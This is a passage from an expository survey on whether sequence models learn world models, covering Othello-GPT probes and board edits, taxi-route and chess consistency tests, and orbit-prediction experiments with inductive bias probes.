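Nanda and colleagues used the same trained network as Li and colleagues, so only the description of the board had changed. Someone who used linear probes only for "black" and "white" would have underestimated what the network contained. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". "Mine" and "yours" are convenient terms for predicting moves because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that uses them needs only one set of rules for finding legal moves.

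In the definition of a world model that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, the new labels change the description φ, which allows a much simpler readout g. Observers have little room here to abuse the choice of φ by trying descriptions until one fits, because a single rule relabels every disc in every game and depends only on whose turn it is.

It is less clear what makes one description more natural than another. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. An observer could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may fit the network's calculation better, since Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance.

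The separate linear directions for "mine" and "yours" may be partial views of a more structured representation. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, but a list of them doesn't show that B4 is next to C4. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe with one vector for each square, one for each colour and a matrix that combines them. They could recover the linear probes from its parameters, and the geometry of those parameters matched the layout of the board.

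### Editing the board

None of this shows that Othello-GPT uses the board when it chooses a move. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game and used the nonlinear probe to read the board. They picked one disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite colour. They had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers also use information from earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change.

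The network then predicted the next move, and the researchers compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If there were eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. If seven of the eight were legal, the error count would be two.

When scored against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised what to play on an impossible board, so this is some of the best evidence that it works out legal moves from the decoded position.

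Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × "mine" direction

where α sets the strength of the push. The average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the error from 2.73 to 0.02. These edits show that Othello-GPT's board is *used*. The edits to latitude in Llama 3 produced nothing comparable, and the Othello test was also stricter, since it required a specific set of moves.

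A network can use the same internal board for games with different rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and its variants, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on one game could edit the board of the other almost as well as probes trained on that game, so the network had not built two separate boards. Another experiment mixed ordinary Othello with a version in which the squares' names were scrambled. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, but a single rotation in each layer brought their similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure.

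A board shared between games is closer to being *deployable*, but these networks trained on both games from the start. Editing an Othello network's moves in the original task can't show whether the network can use its board in a task it learns later.

### How an edit can mislead

An edit can change a model's output even when the edited quantity doesn't normally affect that output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how editing along one direction can create a causal effect that wasn't there before.

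Suppose a network's activations include two numbers. The first is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but no later calculation uses it. The second is 0 for both cities, but the network would answer "Paris" if it were 1. Neither number normally helps the network tell the cities apart.

| | First number (never read) | Second number (normally 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Rome prompt | −1 | 0 |
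| Rome prompt after the edit | 0 | 1 |

The edit in the last row copies the Paris value into the Rome prompt along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. The prompts differ along the diagonal because of the first number, but the edit has to move both numbers by 1 to remove that difference, and this switches on the second. The network then outputs "Paris", and an observer could easily conclude that it stores the city along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, in a task about who received something in a sentence and in the recall of facts.

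Edits to Othello-GPT are less vulnerable to this illusion. Makelov and colleagues argue that it is less likely in the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, and Nanda and colleagues made their edits there. The effects of these edits are also much harder to produce by accident. A dormant pathway might plausibly switch one answer to another, but it would be strange if dormant pathways for dozens of squares all produced the correct legal moves on thousands of altered boards.

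The edits also can't show that the network finds legal moves only by using the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the board first became fully correct with the layer where the predicted moves did. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared before the correct board, even when the researchers checked only the squares that made each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut based on empty squares and a few neighbours could often succeed. Yet editing the board in late positions still changed the predicted moves as intended, reducing the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses several methods together.

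### Readable directions that don't steer

Researchers often assume that if a probe can read a direction in a model's activations, they can use that direction to control the model. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this assumption on Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. The tasks were simple contrasts between answers, some with distracting cues or a strong prior expectation. At each point, Xun trained a probe to read the relevant variable, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured whether the model's answers improved.

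The probes were almost perfect after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the answers worse. The variable became up to 57 times more prominent in the activations during training, but the effect of the edit did not increase to match.

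The paper's data mostly show directions that become readable but never causal, despite its subtitle, "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal". Only one combination had a clear positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000. Xun accepts that this one result among 48 may be due to chance.

Xun edited only one place in the network, which may not have been enough. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's moves changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still have access to the old information or may undo the edit. Some of Xun's directions could therefore belong to representations that the models do use. The edit's effect was also harder to measure in large models, where even the biggest effect in the study was no larger than the typical effect of a random push. Still, the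 experiment establishes that excellent decoding doesn't guarantee that an edit will change the model's behavior, even in a model that has finished training.

Recent work on the rules of Othello has so far been limited to decoding. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. The probes can also identify whether an illegal move lands on an occupied square, fails to trap a disc or would be legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing these signals would make the network break a particular rule, which they leave to future work.

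### A bag of heuristics

A probe reads the finished board but doesn't show how the network computed it. In 2024, students in a research programme led by Nanda examined individual neurons to find out. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, they concluded that Othello-GPT probably computes the board with "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board". They called this a *bag of heuristics*, a heuristic being a rule of thumb that is usually right. They didn't rule out that the network also contains a more compact procedure.

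One of their examples involves A4, B4, C4 and D4, which form a line from the edge of the board to the centre. A neuron in an early layer follows this rule:

If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are full, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player.

Suppose Black plays A4 while White has discs on B4 and C4 and Black has one on D4. Black traps the two white discs, so B4, C4 and D4 are now black and the rule gives the right answer. But suppose B4 was already black and White had discs on C4 and D4. Black's new disc traps nothing along this line, and C4 and D4 stay white. The neuron is still active because the rule requires only that B4 and C4 are occupied, whatever their colour. The neuron therefore pushes the representation of C4 and D4 towards the wrong player, and other neurons have to correct it. The students found that in cases like this the model took more layers to represent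 the board correctly.

The rule also applies only to this line. Other neurons handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board, whereas a person who understands trapping can apply it anywhere. Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's epicycles, a complicated collection of circles that predicted the planets' positions, and doubts that the network's rules would transfer to a 10 × 10 board.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules on a larger scale. For each neuron, they trained a small decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board) to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, where many neurons help select legal moves, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). For example, one neuron might respond when a particular diagonal makes H3 a legal move.

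Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern. They compared target positions, where that pattern made a move legal, with comparison positions, where another pattern made the same move legal. Outside the squares near the centre, the move's probability fell to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of target positions and 0.76 per cent of comparison positions. The neurons therefore do some of what their rules describe. But the effect was much smaller in most target positions, and more than half of the neurons in the layer had no good description of this kind, so a large part of the network's method is still unexplained.

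### Can local rules make up a board?

The local rules are compatible with the evidence for a board, because the probes and edits tested the finished representation, while the students studied the calculations that produce it. An electronic calculator adds numbers correctly using simple parts that each respond to only a few neighbouring signals. If Othello-GPT's rules together give the right state of every square, and later layers use that state to choose moves, then the network has a board, even if the rules that produce it are untidy.

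The network's design also makes it difficult to update the board one move at a time, as an ordinary program would. Othello-GPT has only 8 layers and a game can have 60 moves, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it can't perform a separate update for each move in sequence. It has to work out the effects of many moves at the same time. A large set of approximate rules that correct one another may be a sensible way to do this, rather than a sign that training failed to find something better.

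Othello-GPT is less reliable than a calculator, however. A calculator's parts give the exact sum for any numbers that fit on its display, while Othello-GPT's rules have exceptions, and the accuracy of its decoded board falls towards the end of the game. The important question is how well the rules hold up in unfamiliar games. The edits to impossible boards don't answer it, because they put the altered board directly into the activations. They test whether the network can find legal moves on an unfamiliar board, but skip the earlier stage, in which it works out the board from a list of moves. The rule about A4 belongs to that earlier stage.

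Training data affect that stage. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and others on a network trained on championship games. The network sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games didn't have these problems.

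The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games has a world model under the minimal definition, which requires only a structured representation on which success depends. It might not have one under a stricter definition that excludes patchworks of local rules, even though the edits would have exactly the same effects.

### Andrew Ng's inference

Othello-GPT has influenced the wider debate about whether language models understand the world. Mitchell became "quite impressed" after the linear probes appeared and an attempt with collaborators to disprove the result failed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the network as an example in arguing that language models can have a form of understanding. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, cited the Othello result as a reason to think that language models understand the world to some extent.

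The experiments do support part of this inference, because they refute the general claim that a network trained to predict the next token can learn only surface statistics. Othello-GPT was trained only on sequences of tokens, but it formed a representation of the hidden state that produced them and used it to predict moves.

But prediction may not lead to a world model in a chatbot, because the conditions it depends on are unusually favourable in Othello. The board completely determines which moves are legal, every token changes it, and the network saw 20 million games with little else to learn. Ordinary text describes its subjects incompletely and sometimes falsely, and a model can often predict the next word without tracking the situation in detail. Even in Othello, success depended on plenty of data. When Yuan and Søgaard trained their models on only 2,000 random games, between 34 and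 77 per cent of the predicted moves were illegal. Models pretrained on ordinary text usually did no better than models trained from scratch, so whatever they had learned about the world from text helped them little with the board.

Ng's "to some extent" doesn't specify which abilities come with understanding. A person who understands an Othello position can say who is ahead, explain why a move is illegal or set up the same position on another board. Othello-GPT's vocabulary contains 60 squares and no words, so it can't report anything about its board. The experiments tested its use of the board only in choosing moves.

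## Taxi routes and chess games checked against a known map

In the Othello experiments, researchers looked for a representation of the board in a network's activations. Researchers can also compare a network's outputs with a complete description of the domain, without examining its activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan and tested whether the routes the networks produced were consistent with the real street map.

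The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, each running in one of eight compass directions. Each training route has a starting point, a destination, a list of directions and a token that marks the end. Vafa and colleagues made three training sets. One contains 2.9 million shortest routes between places where real taxis picked up and dropped off passengers. Another has 31 million routes that are shortest when simulated traffic slows some streets. The third has 91 million random walks, in which the taxi turns at random at every intersection.

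All three networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Their most likely next turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, between 96 and 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-route network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time.

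### Same state, same continuations

To define what a network with the right map would do, Vafa and colleagues used the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the late 1950s. It applies to domains with a finite number of states, in which each move leads from one state to exactly one other. If L(h) is the set of all legal continuations after a history h, then

h₁ and h₂ lead to the same state exactly when L(h₁) = L(h₂)

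For a taxi, the history is the route so far, and the state is the current intersection together with the destination.

Suppose a town's junctions form a three-by-three grid, and its streets are all one-way, running north or east. A taxi starts in the south-west corner. The routes "north, east" and "east, north" both end at the central junction, while "north" alone ends halfway up the western side.

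| Route so far | Junction | North legal? | East legal? | "East, north" legal? | "East, east" legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north, east | centre | yes | yes | yes | no |
| east, north | centre | yes | yes | yes | no |
| north | middle of western side | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*Sequence compression* tests whether a network treats two histories that lead to the same state alike. A network that allowed "east, east" after the second route but not after the first would fail, because both routes end at the centre. *Sequence distinction* tests whether a network treats different states differently. A network that never allowed "east, east" would fail to distinguish the centre from the western junction.

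In the compression test, Vafa and colleagues took two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. They had the network generate 30 continuations after one route, then checked them after the other. The pair failed if any turn in any continuation had a probability of 1 per cent or less after the other route. In the distinction test, they looked for the shortest continuations that are legal in one state but not in the other, such as "east, east". *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the network also treats differently in the two states. *Precision* is the share of the differences in the network's behaviour that match real differences between the states.

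Checking one turn at a time would miss both errors in the example, since north and east are legal at both junctions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network whose next moves were exactly right after every possible history would have the complete map. But a network whose next moves are only nearly right can still have a very inaccurate map. Their most extreme example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, even though its distinction recall is zero.

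### Detours and random walks

Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network then had to find its way from the new position.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
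|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two thirds of routes would have no detour. The shortest-route network produced valid routes 69 per cent of the time, which suggests that it hardly ever recovered from even one detour.

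Random walks probably helped because they show a network what happens after turns a sensible driver wouldn't make. The random-walk network was also much larger than the shortest-route network, with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million, but size can't explain the whole difference. The network trained on routes with traffic was just as large and processed more tokens in total, yet it did no better than the small one. The two Othello networks differed in the same way, with compression scores of 0.98 for the one trained on random games and 0.00 for the one trained on championship games.

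Even the random-walk network failed half of the compression tests. To see what map its outputs implied, Vafa and colleagues had it generate 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections. An algorithm then drew the streets these routes would need, adding a false street only when a route made an illegal turn. The resulting map had flyovers across other streets, and streets labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, the researchers added random errors to valid routes at the same rate as the network's, and the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

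The compression score depends heavily on how likely a turn must be to count as allowed. The random-walk network scored 0.50 with a threshold of 1 per cent, but only 0.16 with a threshold of 10 per cent. At one in 10,000 it scored 0.79, and its distinction recall was still 0.97. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. No threshold gave a perfect result, but at one in 10,000 the network looks much closer to having a coherent map than its score of 0.50 suggests.

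### A correct map and a lost taxi

The drawn map shows which streets would have to exist for the network's outputs to be valid, but the network's internal map could be different. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the random-walk network's activations and found what they call a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan.

The researchers computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the network's activations there and subtracting the overall average. Comparing new activations with these averages identified the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding that of another near the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 test cases, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the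 new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 per cent of cases when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. The network therefore uses the map, as Othello-GPT uses its board. The map also includes the streets, since probes could predict where a legal turn would lead 89 per cent of the time for intersections left out of their training.

The network has a separate representation of the direction to the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of turns were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent. The network therefore uses different parts to represent the streets and to find the way to a destination.

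Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to errors about where the taxi is. The network represents thousands of intersections as directions in a space of only a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, noise can make the signal for another one stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The serious failures are concentrated at positions at least 60 turns into a trip and at least 20 turns from the destination. Such positions make up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary trips. In trips like those behind the drawn map, they make up 5.4 per cent of positions but account for 57 per cent of the trips that leave the map.

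The network often fails the compression test because it loses track of the taxi's position somewhere along the continuation, not because it confuses the two routes' endpoints. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations after both routes identified the correct shared intersection. They also kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination. Compression was 0.98 when the destination was at most four turns away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 turns away.

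But position errors may not explain everything. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position to the activations after every turn, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success in a test with deliberately unhelpful detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Their defence also covers only the random-walk network. With the same method, they could reliably identify just 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17 per cent in the network trained with traffic. Vafa and colleagues got much better results from those two networks with a trained probe, so the averages may miss some of what the networks encode, but there is no comparable evidence that either has a usable street map.

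Some of the random-walk network's weakness came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained for six passes through the random walks, compared with one pass by Vafa and colleagues. Compression rose to 0.65, and 85 per cent of routes were valid with 75 per cent detours. Also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95 per cent. Training it to predict several tokens at once improved the detour results but not compression, although *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports gains in both.

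### Chess games chosen to force an error

Random detours may miss a network's worst weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, instead search for legal chess games that lead a network to make an illegal move. They call a network *sound* if it never continues a legal game illegally, so a single counterexample refutes soundness. This avoids choosing a probability threshold.

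They trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. The network plays Black, and the attacking program plays White. Before each move, the program tries every legal move *a* and calculates

score(a) = the highest probability the network gives to any illegal reply to a

It then plays the move with the highest score. The attack succeeds if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly signals that the game is over. Each test began with one of 1,000 openings from the network's training games.

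The table gives results for networks trained with standard next-token prediction. In the two attack columns, the network sampled each token from its four most likely options.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games with an error, White moves at random | Games with an error, White searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 89% | 99.5% |
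| 10 million random | 99.9% | 70% | 96% |
| 500,000 human | 96.4% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 8 million by chess programs | 99.8% | 33% | 79% |
| 16 million human | 99.9% | 25% | 65% |

None of the 24 networks was sound, and neither were 24 others with a more modern design. A network that almost always moves legally in ordinary games can break the rules in most games against the search. Playing the legal move that the network rates least likely, as in one of Vafa and colleagues' detour tests, was usually no better at exposing errors than playing at random.

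Random training data seem to be a disadvantage here, unlike in Manhattan and Othello, but the networks trained on good games benefited from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test on the network trained on 16 million human games, this time always using its most likely token. The search succeeded in about 39 per cent of games with openings from the training data, and in 86 per cent after 60 random legal moves. Good players avoid most legal positions, so a network that imitates them may rarely reach the positions where its knowledge of the rules fails.

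The success rates also include failures other than errors about how pieces move. About half of the successful attacks on the network trained on 10 million random games ended with the network wrongly predicting that the game was over. Many networks also broke down abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data, especially those trained to predict all the legal moves at once. That training method made the networks last longer, but attacks still succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. Like the taxi network's predictions on long trips, these networks' predictions depend on the length of the history, which has very little effect on which moves are legal on a given board.

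Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the boards that probes decode affect the networks' moves. If they do, making the decoded board inaccurate should cause illegal moves. In one attack, White chose the moves that made it as inaccurate as possible. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, this caused an illegal move in 54 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent for random moves and 97 per cent for the search.

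Other networks learned to predict moves and support an accurate board probe at the same time. With enough games, their decoded boards were almost perfect, but the networks were about as easy to defeat as before. When the attack on the probe forced the network jointly trained on 16 million human games to make an illegal move, the decoded board was accurate enough to rule that move out 98 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next move.

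That conclusion may hold only for the last layer, the only one where Balogh and Jelasity trained probes. A network could use a board in its middle layers to choose a move and still carry an unused copy to the last layer. In the taxi network, edits to the position worked best at layer 11 of 48, and edits to Othello-GPT's board also worked in earlier layers. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the chess board in the middle layers, so their results don't contradict the Othello experiments, but they do show that an accurate board probe doesn't guarantee legal play.

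### From small networks to general models

MIT's news release about the taxi study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), made the result sound broader than it was. It reported that detours "caused all the navigation models to fail" and quoted Vafa as saying that closing 1 per cent of streets cut accuracy to 67 per cent. The researchers had replaced 1 per cent of turns without closing any streets, and the random-walk network still produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time. Quanta Magazine repeated the claim about blocked streets and called the network a large language model, so readers could easily have concluded that a chatbot had failed the test.

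The taxi networks were trained without any English text, and they had to output each turn without writing down where they were. A chatbot's training data describes Manhattan in many forms, and the chatbot can work out its position in text before answering. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how good a chatbot's map is. But they also expose a flaw in using next-step accuracy as evidence of a world model, and this applies to models of any size because the flaw is in the test.

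Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to general models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. A puzzle's state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. The researchers then gave it two different lists of clues that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether each of five further statements was possible under each list. GPT-4's answers for the two lists agreed on all five statements for only 21 per cent of states, and the other models scored between 8 and 53 per cent. The test is strict, because a single disagreement counts as a failure. If disagreements were independent, a score of 21 per cent would mean that GPT-4 was consistent on about 73 per cent of individual statements. That is poor for such a small puzzle, but it suggests that GPT-4 has at least a partial model of the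 seats.

Later models have also had trouble keeping track of states. In *ChessArena* (2025), models had to reconstruct a chessboard from a list of moves, and only OpenAI's o3 did so satisfactorily. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), models must give the complete state of a small grid world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95 per cent of the time after one event but only 13 per cent after 64. An error rate of about 3 per cent per event would be enough to cause this decline, so the model could have learned each kind of event well and still lose track of the grid, much as the taxi network loses its position despite having a good map.

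In ordinary language, a change of wording can reasonably shift the probabilities of continuations a little, so requiring them to be exactly equal is too strict. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* (2025), therefore allow the probabilities to differ by a limited amount between histories that lead to the same state, and require a minimum difference between histories that don't. Their method still needs precisely stated rules, which nobody has for most subjects people discuss with chatbots. Vafa, Chang and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), turned to testing how models adapt to new tasks.

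Researchers can also compare a model's answers with one another. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025), found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they reworded a question or asked it in another language. Those mistakes seem to come from something stable in the model rather than from chance. But its answers often conflicted when substantially different questions depended on the same information. GPT-4o may have had several unconnected representations of the same facts, or one representation that it used for only some of the questions.

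## Planetary orbits predicted without Newton's law

The taxi and chess experiments tested networks on the task they were trained on, but a world model should also make new tasks easier to learn. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict the planets' positions accurately. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict orbits and then tested whether it could easily learn to predict the forces behind them. Developers train a *foundation model* on a large body of data and then adapt it to many tasks.

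### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each sequence lists the positions of these bodies at regular intervals of either a week or six months. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own token. They then trained a transformer, the standard type of network for language models, with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

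The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, which means that they continued its training on a small set of examples of the new task. They began with the eight planets of our own solar system and gave the correct force, with its direction, for 1 per cent of the positions. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. Since the masses don't change during an orbit, this scaling removes them from the problem, and the network only had to learn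 that the force points towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Its predictions were poor. As a control, the researchers used an "oracle", a simple method that receives the true state and averages the known forces for the two most similar states. The oracle predicted the forces well from the same number of examples.

In a larger test, the network learned to predict only the strength of the force, in 10,000 solar systems. The researchers then used *symbolic regression*, in which an algorithm searches through formulas for one that fits a set of numbers. It could combine the masses and the distance by operations such as addition, multiplication, sines and exponentials. They repeated the search on five random samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies:

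| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas omit distance, and none contains both masses and the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

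The experiment shows that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but not that the network calculates the cosine of a cosine. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, even if no simple rule produced them, so we would expect it to return five unrelated formulas if the predictions followed no simple law.

The comparison with the oracle is also a little unfair in this larger test. A planet much lighter than its star follows practically the same path whatever its mass, so the network can't infer the planet's mass from its positions, whereas the oracle receives the mass directly. The researchers partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training examples. They also trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the movement of both bodies reveals more about their masses. Symbolic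 regression then gave F ∝ m₁ × e^(−r), which is still wrong, although the force now weakens with distance.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test. A few examples always fit several rules, and the test examines which kind of rule a learner tends to adopt, called its *inductive bias*. Every learner needs such a bias, because no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible rules. A network that has learned a world model should tend to adopt rules that depend on the state.

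They call the test an *inductive bias probe*, although it doesn't read activations like the probes for latitude or Othello boards. It measures how a network learns. For a domain with a limited number of states, it works as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all inputs leading to the same state have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs.
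3. Have the copy predict the labels of other inputs.
4. Repeat the process 100 times, each time with new random labels and a fresh copy of the original network.

The researchers don't count correct answers, since the examples may leave the labels of some states open. They instead compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects states by giving the same answer for inputs in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states by giving different answers for inputs in different states:

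R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa illustrates one of the domains with a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". If there are two pads and the frog starts on the first, the inputs "stay" and "right, left" both lead to the same state, with the frog on the first pad, while "right" and "stay, right" both lead to the other state, with the frog on the second.

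Now suppose the examples label only "stay, stay", which ends on the first pad, and "right, stay", which ends on the second. A network could fit them by tracking the frog, or by checking whether the frog has ever called "right". With the second rule, it would make these predictions:

| Labels of first / second pad | "stay" (first pad) | "right, left" (first pad) | "right" (second pad) | "stay, right" (second pad) |
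|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 / 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two inputs for the first pad get the same prediction in two of the four rows, and the two inputs for the second pad do so in all four. R-IB is therefore (2 + 4)/8 = 0.75. Four pairs of inputs come from different pads, which makes 16 comparisons over the four rows. The predictions match in 12 of them, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

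A network that tracked the frog would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because the two pads' random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that a perfect network scores 1 on both. Neither score alone shows that a network tracks the frog, because a network that always answers 1 also has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has the same D-IB as one that tracks the frog.

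Orbits need a different version of the test because their states vary continuously. The researchers use random linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities as labels, and compare the network's predictions with those of an oracle that knows these quantities. The orbit network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

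### Lily pads and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to rows of two to five lily pads and to Othello, using five types of network. On their original task, all five types gave a legal top prediction every time on the lily pads and at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello.

The networks did well on the inductive bias probe when there were few pads, but their scores fell as the number of pads rose, and the transformer did worst. MIT's article attributes the decline to an increase in the number of dimensions, but the frog always moved along a single line.

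The researchers also gave the test to untrained networks, which learned the labels starting from random weights. The table shows how the scores changed with training on move prediction:

| Network | Five pads, R-IB | Five pads, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
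| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

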